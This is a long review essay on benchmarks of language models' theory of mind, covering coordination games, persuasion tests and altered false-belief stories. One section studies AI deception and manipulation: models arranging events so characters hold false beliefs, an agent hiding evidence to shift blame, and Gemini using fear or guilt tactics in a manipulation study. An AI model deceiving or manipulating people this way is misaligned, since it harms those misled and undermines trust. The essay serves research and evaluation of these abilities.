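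One task required the agents to put a picture frame on the right cabinet. Agent 0 knew it was cabinet 43 but could not enter the kitchen, where the cabinet was. Agent 1 knew the frame was in a closet that it could not enter. Agent 2 knew neither fact. Agent 0 began by looking for objects and told nobody about the cabinet. In turn 5, agent 1 guessed that the right cabinet was 40 and asked agent 2 to put the frame there, which agent 2 did in turn 10. Agent 0 named the right cabinet in turn 16, when the task was almost over and agent 2 had no messages left.

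**What the agents need to know.** Juneja and colleagues describe the required knowledge with an operator, *K*. If *φ* is a fact, such as "the frame is on cabinet 43", then

*K*₁(*φ*)

means that agent 1 knows it. This counts as true once agent 1 has observed the fact or received a message about it. The operator can be nested:

*K*₀(*K*₁(*φ*))

means that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows it. The depth of a task is the largest number of nested *K*s in its goal. About 37% of the tasks have a depth of 1, 26% a depth of 2 and 36% a depth of 3. At depth 1, an agent formally only needs to learn a fact, and at depth 2 it needs to consider what somebody else knows.

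A team succeeds if it achieves the physical goals, such as getting the frame onto the right cabinet. The researchers turn the *K* statements, which don't count towards success, into questions that each agent answers at the end, such as what agent 2 would report about cabinet 31. The same task therefore measures functional theory of mind through the physical result and literal theory of mind through the answers.

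**Checking the tasks.** An AI coding agent writes the tasks, and two language models judge their quality. A planning program can also check that a solution exists. It treats knowledge as an ordinary fact that actions can make true. Suppose agent 0 must come to know that agent 1 knows a bowl is on the table, and agent 1 has two messages. The program can find this plan:

1. Agent 1 puts the bowl on the table.
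2. Agent 1 sees it there, so *K*₁(*φ*) is true.
3. Agent 1 tells agent 0 that the bowl is on the table, so *K*₀(*φ*) is true.
4. Agent 1 uses its second message to tell agent 0 that it knows this, so *K*₀(*K*₁(*φ*)) is true.

A person would not need the second message, because the first already shows that the sender knows where the bowl is. Depth may therefore overstate how much reasoning about minds a task requires. The planner can also use everyone's private facts, so it can prove that a solution exists but not that the agents could reasonably be expected to find it. Results for teams of people would have helped to settle this, but Juneja and colleagues report none.

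The researchers also do a control run in which all the agents can see all the private facts. If the agents still fail, the researchers reject the task, because something other than missing information must be causing the failure, such as trouble finding or moving objects. Without this control, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. In the real test, the agents get twice as many turns and messages as in the control run. If they fail then, the cause is very likely the missing information, although they may have understood who lacked it and still planned badly.

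To make new tasks harder, the coding agent is given earlier tasks as examples, most of which GPT-5.4, Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3.2 had failed. Failed tasks made up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. New tasks can become examples in turn, so the benchmark can keep getting harder as models improve.

### Can the models report more than they can use?

Juneja and colleagues tested seven models, running each task three times. On the hard set, no model solved any task in all three runs (a Pass^3 of 0%). On average, the models answered 45% of the questions about knowledge correctly. The researchers conclude that models can often report what their partners know but can't reliably use that information.

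That comparison sets success in all three runs against average success in a single run. This table gives the single-run averages for both, in percent:

| Model | Acting, standard | Answering, standard | Acting, hard | Answering, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39 | 28 | 7 | 63 |
| Gemini-Flash | 43 | 28 | 4 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 18 | 3 | 44 |
| o3 | 13 | 34 | 5 | 53 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 44 |
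| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 22 | 3 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 37 |
| Average | 19 | 19 | 5 | 45 |

The gap is still large on the hard set, at 5% versus 45%. The standard set shows no gap on average, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering.

How the researchers selected tasks probably explains part of this gap. According to an appendix, a task entered the benchmark only if the target model failed it with partial information and solved it with full information. The hard set relied even more on past failures. This selection lowers the scores for acting by design, but the researchers did not also select for wrong answers to the questions. A gap could therefore appear even if models were equally good at acting and answering questions.

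But selection can't be the whole explanation. Gemini-Pro's score for acting fell from 39% to 7% even though the Gemini models were not among the targets. The hard tasks evidently expose weaknesses that different developers' models share.

It is harder to explain why the models answered more than twice as many questions correctly on the hard set as on the standard set. Perhaps the questions were easier, since a team that does and says little leaves less to keep track of. Some of the low scores on the standard set may also be due to technical errors. The runs for Kimi, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek were incomplete, and the researchers counted missing attempts as failures. DeepSeek's 0% on the standard set is hard to believe given its 37% on the hard set.

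The timing of the questions matters too. By the end of the picture-frame task, agent 0 might well have been able to say what its partners knew, but that wouldn't show it had worked this out by turn 5, when the information would have been useful.

The models also appear to have attempted only 40 of the 150 tasks that Juneja and colleagues describe in each set. On the standard set, Gemini-Pro's Pass^3 was 12.5%, which is exactly 5 tasks out of 40 but would be 18.75 out of 150. The other overall Pass@3 and Pass^3 scores are also multiples of 2.5%, and the margins of error fit 120 runs per model, not 450. With 40 tasks, a model that could solve 7% of such tasks three times in a row would still have about a 5% chance of a Pass^3 of zero.

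The researchers read 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to poor management of who knew what. Agents withheld facts until it was too late, spent messages on the wrong partner, or asked a partner to act in a room it could not enter. In one run, an agent tried twice to message someone it was not allowed to contact. Between the two attempts, it messaged the one partner it could reach about something less important than the fact the team needed.

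Some of the other examples are less convincing:

- In one, an agent opened a fridge and never told the others. Only the physical goals count towards success, and the fridge was open, so this silence can't be what made the team fail. The team was also still looking for a bottle.
- In another, the shared goal required an open fridge and one agent's private goal required a closed one. The agent announced that it would close the fridge and then did so. Juneja and colleagues say that it failed to consider how its teammates would respond, but it was also pursuing a goal they had given it.

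So 37 out of 40 probably overstates how many failures were caused by poor tracking of knowledge. A separate experiment gives better evidence that such tracking is difficult. When the researchers let the private facts include instructions on how to coordinate, the average success rate rose from 27% to 44%. Working out whom to tell, and when, is clearly part of the problem, but it doesn't seem to be the only part, because most runs still failed.

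### Picking the same word

A team can fail at any of the many steps in a household task. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) reduces coordination to a single choice. In its Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, two copies of a model see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating. The task is named after Schelling points, which are choices that stand out enough for people to settle on them without talking.

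Each copy has a profession. In one game, player 1 is a tailor, player 2 is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", in random order. The best choice is supposed to depend on what the players know about each other:

| What they know | Expected word |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches |
| The tailor knows the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is | scalpel |
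| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle |

In the first case, "stitches" fits both professions. In the second, the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring but knows that the other player knows the surgeon's profession, so the surgeon should pick "scalpel". The tailor should anticipate this and pick "scalpel" instead of "fabric". In the third case, neither player can expect the other to think of their profession, so both should pick "bicycle". The prompts always make clear who knows what.

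The expected word is not the only rational choice, because any word wins if both players pick it. The case for "scalpel" is strong, since it relies on the one profession that both players know. When both professions are known, "stitches" is a natural choice, but "bicycle" also stands out as the only word that fits neither profession. The case for "bicycle" is weakest when neither player knows the other's profession. "Bicycle" is still the odd one out, but "stitches" also stands out because it is related to both "fabric" and "scalpel".

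Two copies of a model could also agree by always picking the word that comes first alphabetically. Across the ten sets of words and three conditions, they would win all 30 games but get credit for the expected word in only 10. Scoring the expected word is therefore a better test of whether a model used the information about who knows what than of whether it played well. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, so we don't know how often two humans would choose "bicycle".

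They tested 14 models with three prompts. One asked for an immediate answer, one asked the model to think step by step, and one told it to consider what each player knew about the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the expected word in nearly every game when both professions were known and when only the surgeon's was. Most of the other models picked it in fewer than half of the games in the first case and in about 20–30% in the second. When neither profession was known, most models picked it in 10–30% of games with the third prompt and almost never with the other two. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled in these games without the third prompt.

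If both players chose at random, they would both choose the expected word in about 6% of games (1 in 16). The weaker models usually did better than that in the first two conditions. But each combination of model, condition and prompt had only ten games, and two of the ten word sets are nearly identical. Three successes in ten games are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

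Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word sets, judged the models' written reasoning and got the best score. Its judgments did not affect the scores, because a program can check whether two words match. Writing the word sets is more of a concern, since the model and its copy probably associate the same words with each profession. However, the same sets appeared in all three conditions. To know when to switch from "stitches" to "scalpel", the model had to use the information about who knew what, not just its familiarity with the words.

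Rocca and colleagues conclude that only frontier models can handle the task. Their conclusion rests almost entirely on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the other models tested were a lightweight Gemini and models with 1 to 31 billion parameters. The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The models' written reasoning partly shows what went wrong. When only the surgeon's profession was known to both players, the player who knew more usually caused the failure by picking their own word or the shared one. One model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew the tailor's profession, contrary to the prompt. When neither profession was known, models often picked the word for their own profession, as if it would stand out to anyone. People make similar mistakes. Juneja and colleagues note that psychologists have found that adults under mental load may fall back on their own perspective even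 when they have full access to their partner's.

In many other failed games, the models correctly tracked what both players knew and still didn't match. Rocca and colleagues see this as a weakness in turning correct inferences into action, the gap Riemer and colleagues described. They have not yet measured how well Gemini's judgments of the reasoning agree with people's, so the number of such cases is uncertain. Some may not involve a mistake, because both players can have a sensible reason for their choice and still lose. For example, one might settle on "bicycle" because it is the odd one out, and the other on "stitches" because it connects the rest.

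## Persuading others and creating beliefs in them

Persuasion aims to change what others know or want, whereas the household tasks and word games required models to act on what others already knew. Researchers have tested models on persuasion in three ways. In the first, a model reads a conversation in which one person persuades another, then answers questions about what each of them thinks. In the second, the model tries to persuade someone by choosing which facts to mention. In the third, it arranges events so that someone sees some things but not others and forms a particular belief. The first requires only literal theory of mind, while the other two require functional theory of mind.

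### Reading a persuasive conversation

*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains about 19,000 multiple-choice questions on 525 persuasive dialogues taken from an existing collection generated by language models. In one dialogue, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, but she would rather go shopping. After each exchange, the model answers questions about what each person wants, is trying to do, and believes about the other's attitude. It also predicts Bob's next strategy and judges whether a strategy is effective.

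These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and for three graduate students, whose majority vote counted as the human answer:

| Question | Guessing | Students | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader's desire | 50 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| Other person's desire | 33 | 85 | 50 | 69 |
| Persuader's belief | 25 | 92 | 89 | 84 |
| Other person's belief | 25 | 88 | 80 | 84 |
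| Persuader's intention | 17 | 78 | 46 | 46 |
| Other person's intention | 25 | 95 | 89 | 88 |
| Next strategy | 25 | 87 | 73 | 77 |
| Is the strategy effective? | 50 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

The persuader's desire is easy to identify because it never changes. Bob wants Alice to come on the tour throughout the dialogue. Alice's desire does change, and models made most of their mistakes about people like her in the middle of the dialogue, when the person was wavering. GPT-4o's score of 50% probably doesn't mean that it is bad at recognising reluctance, because several much smaller models scored about 70% on the same questions. GPT-4o may just have used a different threshold between "neutral" and "likely".

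The low scores on the persuader's intention are also doubtful. The six options come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion, such as scarcity, authority and liking. Yu and colleagues give an example of a typical mistake, in which Bob recommends Bali for its rafting, volcanoes and hidden waterfalls. GPT-4o answered that he was offering benefits, but the labelled answer was that he was presenting the experience as unique or scarce. Both answers seem reasonable. The researchers suspect that training for politeness biases models towards the "benefits" answer. But another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied most of these labels, and the students agreed with them only 78% of the time.

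Yu and colleagues also counted how often a model correctly answered every question about the other person's desire in a dialogue. GPT-4o did so in 19% of dialogues and the students in 61.11%. The human sample seems to have been very small, since 61.11% is 11 out of 18. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's figure fell to 6.57%, although it answered more of the individual questions correctly. The 6.57% may be a copying error, because a much smaller model has the same figure in the same table.

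### Choosing what to tell someone

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which a model has to decide what to say to someone rather than only read about characters. As the persuader, it has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The proposals affect three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each thing, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target starts with only five.

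The target is a simple program. It gives a proposal one point for each effect it is programmed to favor, subtracts one for each effect it is programmed to oppose, and picks the proposal with the most points. If there is a tie, it keeps its earlier choice. It accepts everything it is told as true, and rhetoric has no effect on it. It truthfully answers questions about its information and preferences but never volunteers either. The persuader can send eight messages and can't make false statements, so the only way to win is to mention some true facts and leave out others.

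Suppose a school is choosing a lunch policy. The target wants lower costs, more choice for students and less animal suffering, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A. At first, the target knows that C gives students more choice, and the other four facts it knows are neutral. It doesn't know that A lowers costs, that C increases animal suffering, or that B lowers both costs and suffering. Here is how its scores change as it learns more:

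| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A lowers costs | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (a tie) |
| C also increases suffering | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Both facts about B as well | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In every game, the persuader has to disclose two particular facts and withhold two others, so neither praising A alone nor revealing everything will work.

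A persuader who mentions facts at random will sometimes win by luck. If it picks *n* times from the nine facts, with repeats allowed, the chance that it mentions both helpful facts and neither harmful one is

*P* = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that the remaining picks include both helpful ones. The highest value is 7.5%, at *n* = 6. Moore and colleagues required a persuader to beat a slightly stricter level of 10%.

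In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to find out by asking. The researchers recruited 124 people online, and people and models each played about 200 games per condition. A later paper, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, added OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These are the percentages of games won:

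| Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 22 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 10–20 | 78 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 6 | 65 |

The first paper's comparisons imply different scores for o1-preview in the hidden condition, but its score was not significantly above 10%. DeepSeek-R1 won about 70% of its revealed games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, won at most 20%. None of these models did well in the hidden condition.

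### Why the hidden condition is so hard for models

In the revealed condition, the persuader mostly has to calculate, but in the hidden condition it first has to realise that it doesn't know what the target wants. Most theory-of-mind tests resemble the revealed condition, because the story contains everything the model needs. A model could therefore do well on them and still fail to persuade a stranger whose views it would have to ask about.

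In about 40% of games, people asked about everything the target knew and liked, while the models did so in at most 23%. In the hidden condition, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. In about an eighth of these games, it disclosed so much that the target settled permanently on the wrong proposal. People won more games as the conversation went on, while models did about as well after one message as after eight.

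In one game that o1-preview won, it kept praising proposal A for speeding up AI development. It asked what the target cared about only after the target had chosen A. The target disliked fast development, so o1-preview had been praising a drawback and won partly by luck.

Moore and colleagues conclude that people plan with theory of mind and language models don't, but their own follow-up tests suggest that this is too strong. When they replaced free conversation with a menu of moves that included asking questions, o1-preview won 80% of the hidden games, about as many as when it could see the answers. It won 60% after seeing an example of a successful game. Each test had only 20 games, but the differences are large. Evidently o1-preview could ask the right questions and use the answers, but in free conversation it started arguing instead. A hint that it might ask questions didn't help much.

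That is still a serious weakness, since real persuaders aren't given a list of options to choose from. But it may have more to do with models' conversational habits than with how they represent minds. In the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues suggest that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations. They accept that weak planning, limited working memory or the target's unnatural replies could produce the same scores.

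Human participants did no better when they could see what the target knew and liked. Some won every game and others won none. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble understanding the instructions.

### Persuading people instead of a program

Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with human volunteers. In one experiment, the volunteers received a list of likes and dislikes and a bonus for choosing accordingly. In another, they followed their own opinions, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. These are the percentages of games won against each kind of target:

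| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 6 | 22 | 65 |
| Volunteers with assigned values | 34 | 51 | 35 | 66 |
| Volunteers with their own values | 37 | 43 | 54 | 94 |

Against volunteers, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed condition. The 94% comes from just 18 games. In the last experiment, the researchers excluded 224 of 422 games because the volunteer's first choice didn't match the values they had estimated.

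The improvement in the hidden condition is still striking, especially because o3 hardly asked the volunteers anything. In the games with assigned values, it asked about their knowledge or preferences only 0.4 times per game and disclosed 4.4 facts. The researchers calculated that the program, given the same facts, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of these games, and the human persuaders' proposals in the same share. o3 and the human persuaders evidently won for reasons that would not have worked on the program.

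Some of those reasons are harmless. Volunteers often said what they wanted to know without being asked. When two proposals looked equally good, they could also go along with the persuader, whereas the program kept its first choice. Volunteers with assigned values almost never made a worse choice than the program would have. When volunteers had their own values, o3 could also try to change what they cared about. In one conversation, for example, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

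A model's success at persuasion is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, and a model that scores poorly in the hidden condition may still be very persuasive. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) improved both a model's inferences and its persuasiveness with a method that guides the model through what the other person wants, what they believe and which strategy to use. But the method also gives the model additional knowledge, so better inferences may not be the whole reason it became more persuasive.

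### Arranging what someone sees

An agent can also change someone's beliefs without telling them anything. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an adapted version of ExploreToM's story generator. The model receives a list of beliefs and has to bring about events that lead the characters to hold them, instead of reading a story and working out what the characters believe.

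For example, one goal is that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, while she is actually in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The solution has three steps:

1. Bring Olivia into the break room and put the laptop there too, so that she sees it.
2. Send her to the cafeteria.
3. Take the laptop to reception while she is away.

The model can take six actions. It can move a character into a room or out of one, put an object in a container or take it out, move an object to another room, and change a property of an object, such as the charge of a laptop. Characters always go where the model sends them and do nothing else. They believe only what they have observed. When they return to a room, they see its current state. They can't see into containers.

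Every goal is made up of one or more base goals, each of which combines one of six kinds of belief with one of four subjects. The six kinds are a true belief, a false belief, and the four ways of nesting one inside the other, such as a true belief about someone else's false belief. The subjects are the room a person is in, the room an object is in, the container an object is in, and the state of an object. Slater and colleagues used all 24 base goals, 64 combinations of two and 32 combinations of three. They set each of the 120 goals in five places (a hotel, a hospital, a wedding reception, a military base and a government building), which makes 600 instances. In 440 of them, at least one belief is false.

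A model passes only if every part of the goal is true at the end. For comparison, each instance also has a question-and-answer version. A program generates a story in which the goal comes true, and the model passes if it correctly answers a question about each part of the goal.

The researchers tested six models and 40 people. Each person did 15 tasks, so there was one human attempt at every instance. People moved characters and objects on a screen, because participants in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with a text version. To take part, people had to pass two practice tasks, with up to five attempts at each, so the human scores describe people who could already do a simple version of the task.

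### Answering and acting on the same goals

These are the pass rates in percent. (Those for people and for true beliefs follow from the averages and variances in the paper's statistical tests.)

| | Answering, false beliefs | Acting, false beliefs | Acting, true beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 | 69 |
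| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 | 0 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 | 0 | 86 |
| People | – | 55 | 89 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at answering questions about false beliefs, and GPT-5 was last among the four newer models. When the models had to act to produce false beliefs, GPT-5 was far ahead and Gemini was last of the four. GPT-5 was also the only model to do better than people, although the difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significant.

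Because each instance has both versions, Slater and colleagues could also compare them task by task. If acting always required everything that answering does and more, a model would almost never act correctly on a task whose questions it got wrong. These are the numbers of false-belief tasks with each outcome:

| | Passed both | Answering only | Acting only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |
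| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |

GPT-5 answered wrongly on 102 tasks and still acted correctly on 74 of them. To measure how well a failure at answering predicts a failure at acting, the researchers used what they call normalised failure lift:

lift = [*P*(fails acting | fails answering) − *P*(fails acting)] / [1 − *P*(fails acting)]

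A lift of 0 means wrong answers don't help predict the model's actions, and a lift of 1 means the model never acts correctly after answering wrongly. GPT-5 failed to act correctly on 28 of the 102 tasks it had answered wrongly (27.5%) and on 90 of all 440 tasks (20.5%), so its lift is 0.070 / 0.795, or about 0.09. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lift of 0.36, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.32 and Claude Opus 4.1 0.15. Wrong answers predict failed actions only moderately well, even for the newer models with the highest lift.

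Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 is different, but suggest that training as an agent may have made it better at tasks in this format. Acting may also have an advantage of its own, because a model that acts can choose the simplest route to the goal, while a model that answers questions has to follow whatever story the program generated. The advantage may disappear as goals get bigger. On another 240 false-belief tasks that combined four or five base goals, GPT-5 passed about 69% by answering and 58% by acting, judging from the researchers' totals. Juneja and colleagues' finding that models can report more than they can use fits the other three newer models well, but fits GPT-5 only on these larger goals.

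### A hotel, a hospital and a wedding

The five settings change the names of the rooms, people and objects but not the logic of the task, so a model that reasons about who saw what should do equally well in all of them. On false beliefs, the standard deviation of pass rates across the settings was about 2 percentage points for people and between 4 and 5 points for the four newer models. The two Haiku models hardly varied because they failed almost everything. Slater and colleagues see the newer models' greater variation as a sign that the models may rely more on associations between words and less on a single general ability.

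The difference between people and models is less certain than these figures suggest. Each setting had only 88 false-belief tasks, so chance alone could produce a spread of roughly 4 or 5 points, and people's results may have been unusually even by luck. An analysis that pooled the models and both versions of the task provides better evidence. Compared with the government building, the odds of success were 29% higher in the hotel and 27% lower at the wedding reception. The setting seems to affect models somewhat, but that analysis did not include people.

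### What this says about manipulation

An AI agent that can control what people see could use this ability for good or ill. Slater and colleagues mention an assistant that makes sure someone notices a friend's flight is delayed, and an agent that hides evidence to blame another agent for its own misconduct. They call the lower scores on false beliefs "a positive signal", because models may be better at honest tasks of this kind than at deceptive ones.

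This is not very reassuring. People scored about 35 points lower at creating false beliefs than true ones, and that doesn't mean they are unlikely to deceive. The gap probably reflects how difficult the tasks are. The model can often give everyone true beliefs by putting them in the same room and doing everything in front of them, which may be why even Claude 3 Haiku did about as well as people on those tasks. To create a false belief, the model has to make sure that someone sees one event and misses another.

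The gap may also shrink as models improve. It was only about 8 points for GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, and Slater and colleagues cite this as a reason for caution. One model is not enough to establish a trend, but stronger models have come out since.

The tests measure what models can do when told to, and give little evidence about what they would choose to do. A model that makes Olivia believe her laptop is at 50% charge when it is at 100% is following an instruction that neither benefits nor harms anyone. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that the goals have no motive, so their results give no evidence about when a model would be inclined to deceive. The characters are also much easier to deceive than people in real life. They never refuse to leave a room, wonder why they have to, or discuss it with each other afterwards. MindGames forbids lying but rewards leaving out inconvenient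 facts, so a high score doesn't show that a model is inclined to mislead people either.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring inclination. The Google DeepMind experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or dietary supplements, and the rest read cards with one-sided information. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In others, they gave it only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive.

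In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when researchers told it to use them, and 8.8% did when they gave it only the hidden goal. Another language model identified the tactics. The two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often, and both did so more often than the cards. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already held. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds need separate tests. The 8.8% doesn't purely measure the model's inclination to manipulate, because the researchers had told it which side to argue for.

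## What happens when familiar tests are altered

Slater and colleagues changed the setting of their tasks but kept the logic, so the right answer should stay the same. Other researchers make small changes that do alter the right answer. Both kinds of small change to a test item are called perturbations.

Suppose that Sally's basket and Anne's box are made of glass. Sally will now see the marble in the box when she comes back, so the correct answer is "the box". A model that only recognises the plot will still answer "the basket". If a model gets both versions right, its answers can't come only from memory of the original. A wrong answer to the new version is harder to interpret, because the model may be repeating a familiar answer, or it may track Sally's beliefs correctly but fail to account for glass being transparent.

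### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's false-belief stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and altered each in four ways. One story is about Sam and the popcorn labelled "chocolate", and in the other, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away.

The model had to complete two sentences about each story. One was about what the character thinks. The other was about what Sam, who is delighted with the bag, loves eating, or about where John will look for the cat. Ullman recorded the probability GPT-3.5 gave to each possible word:

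| Change to the story | Right answer | What the character thinks | Loves eating / will look |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Popcorn story, unchanged* | chocolate | chocolate (99%) | chocolate (82%) |
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate (95%) | popcorn (58%) |
| Sam can't read | not chocolate | chocolate (98%) | chocolate (78%) |
| A friend has told Sam that it's popcorn | popcorn | chocolate (97%) | chocolate (81%) |
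| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | popcorn | chocolate (87%) | chocolate (63%) |
| *Cat story, unchanged* | basket | basket (98%) | basket (98%) |
| A glass chest and a clear plastic box | box | chest (94%) | chest (90%) |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | basket (97%) | basket (74%) |
| Mark phones John to say he'll move the cat | box | basket (97%) | basket (94%) |
| The questions are about Mark | box | basket (99%) | basket (54%) |

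GPT-3.5 preferred the usual answer in 15 of the 16 altered questions. An earlier version of the paper reported that it got the remaining question wrong too, but Ullman had accidentally typed two spaces before "Sam finds the bag", and the extra space changed the model's answer from popcorn to chocolate.

Some of the errors are hard to excuse. The story with the friend states outright that Sam believes the friend. GPT-3.5 also still answered "the glass chest" when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room. It made the same kind of mistake with opaque containers, even though the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

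Other items are less clear-cut. If Sam can't read, she learns nothing from the label, but she also has no reason to think the bag contains popcorn. Ullman only requires that she not believe it contains chocolate, so a question that offers only "popcorn" and "chocolate" has no right answer. In the story with the phone call, Mark tells John what he is *going* to do, but the text still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away.

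The questions about Mark are the best test of the eight. Mark moved the cat himself, so working out where he thinks it is requires no knowledge of glass, labels or lines of sight. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the wrong answer.

### Passing the original and failing the variant

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. The researchers tested 15 models on six sets of questions about social reasoning. For one set, they applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's forty stories, producing 183 items, including the originals and some true-belief controls.

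The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had these scores on the stories about moved objects:

| Version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 83.3% |
| The questions are about the other person | 68.8% |
| Transparent containers | 0% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 0% |

GPT-4's score of 0% is more informative than a low score would be, because a model guessing at random between two containers would be right about half the time. GPT-4 must have consistently chosen the old location.

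An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on". Shapira and colleagues report several such declines from older models to newer ones. But davinci-002 may not have understood the changes any better, since a model that had learned the familiar pattern less thoroughly would also give the familiar answer less often. The sample was also small, with only 73 items across the five versions.

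Contamination can explain this combination of successes and failures, even though Kosinski's stories were newly written. Shapira and colleagues compare one about a bottle of beer labelled "wine" with one about a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files", and the two match almost phrase by phrase. A model that has seen many stories of this kind can learn to answer with whatever is on the label. If the bottle is transparent, the story still has the label and nearly all of the pattern, so the model gives the same answer.

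This can happen even if the model hasn't read any particular test, because a shortcut such as "people look where they first put things" works for every standard transfer story. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, Natalie and Michal are in a room together. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. Nobody leaves, but ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move. It apparently assumed that she had left the room, as a character does in the standard story.

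Training on ordinary text may encourage the same mistake. People seldom write down what is obvious, so a model trained on their writing may be biased toward predicting a surprise, even in a story where someone simply sees a cat and knows where it is. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a story as relevant, including a label the character can't read. Shapira and colleagues offer both explanations but don't test them.

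The researchers tried to test for contamination with an existing set of social-reasoning questions, part of which had never been published. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about the same on the published and unpublished parts. This is some evidence that the models had not memorised the answers to that test, but they could still have trained on similar questions. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training data, so outsiders could not check directly.

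Models probably don't rely on recall alone, because memorised stories would not explain the general mismatch detection that Sahin and colleagues found. But a model with a mechanism for detecting mismatches can still apply it when there is no mismatch.

### Should failures count for more than successes?

Ullman argues that failures on altered tests should outweigh a high average score. If a machine correctly answered a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then failed completely on 213 × 261, we would suspect that it had memorised the times tables rather than learned to multiply, even though it got more than 99% of the questions right. Ullman also thinks that researchers should start out sceptical, because people readily see minds where there are none.

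The argument is sound when the failed question requires only the ability being tested. The kind of error also matters. Someone who answers 55,583 instead of 55,593 probably made a slip while using the right method, whereas someone who answers 12 has no method. GPT-4's scores of zero look more like the second case, because its errors are all in the same direction.

Shapira and colleagues write that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. That standard is too strict, because people also fail some of the altered stories, and nobody concludes that adults lack theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues point out that the alterations also change physical facts, so when a person or a model gets one wrong, we can't easily tell whether they stuck to a familiar script or failed to consider what transparency means.

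Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found a way to separate some of these explanations. They took stories with transparent containers and spelled out one missing inference at a time. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. The researchers used 14 such stories and collected 20 answers to each version from models released in 2023. These are the percentages of correct answers:

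| What the story states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19 | 20 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She looks and recognizes what is inside | 54 | 90 |
| She looks and visualizes what is inside | – | 56 |
| She looks and recognizes what the label says | – | 27 |

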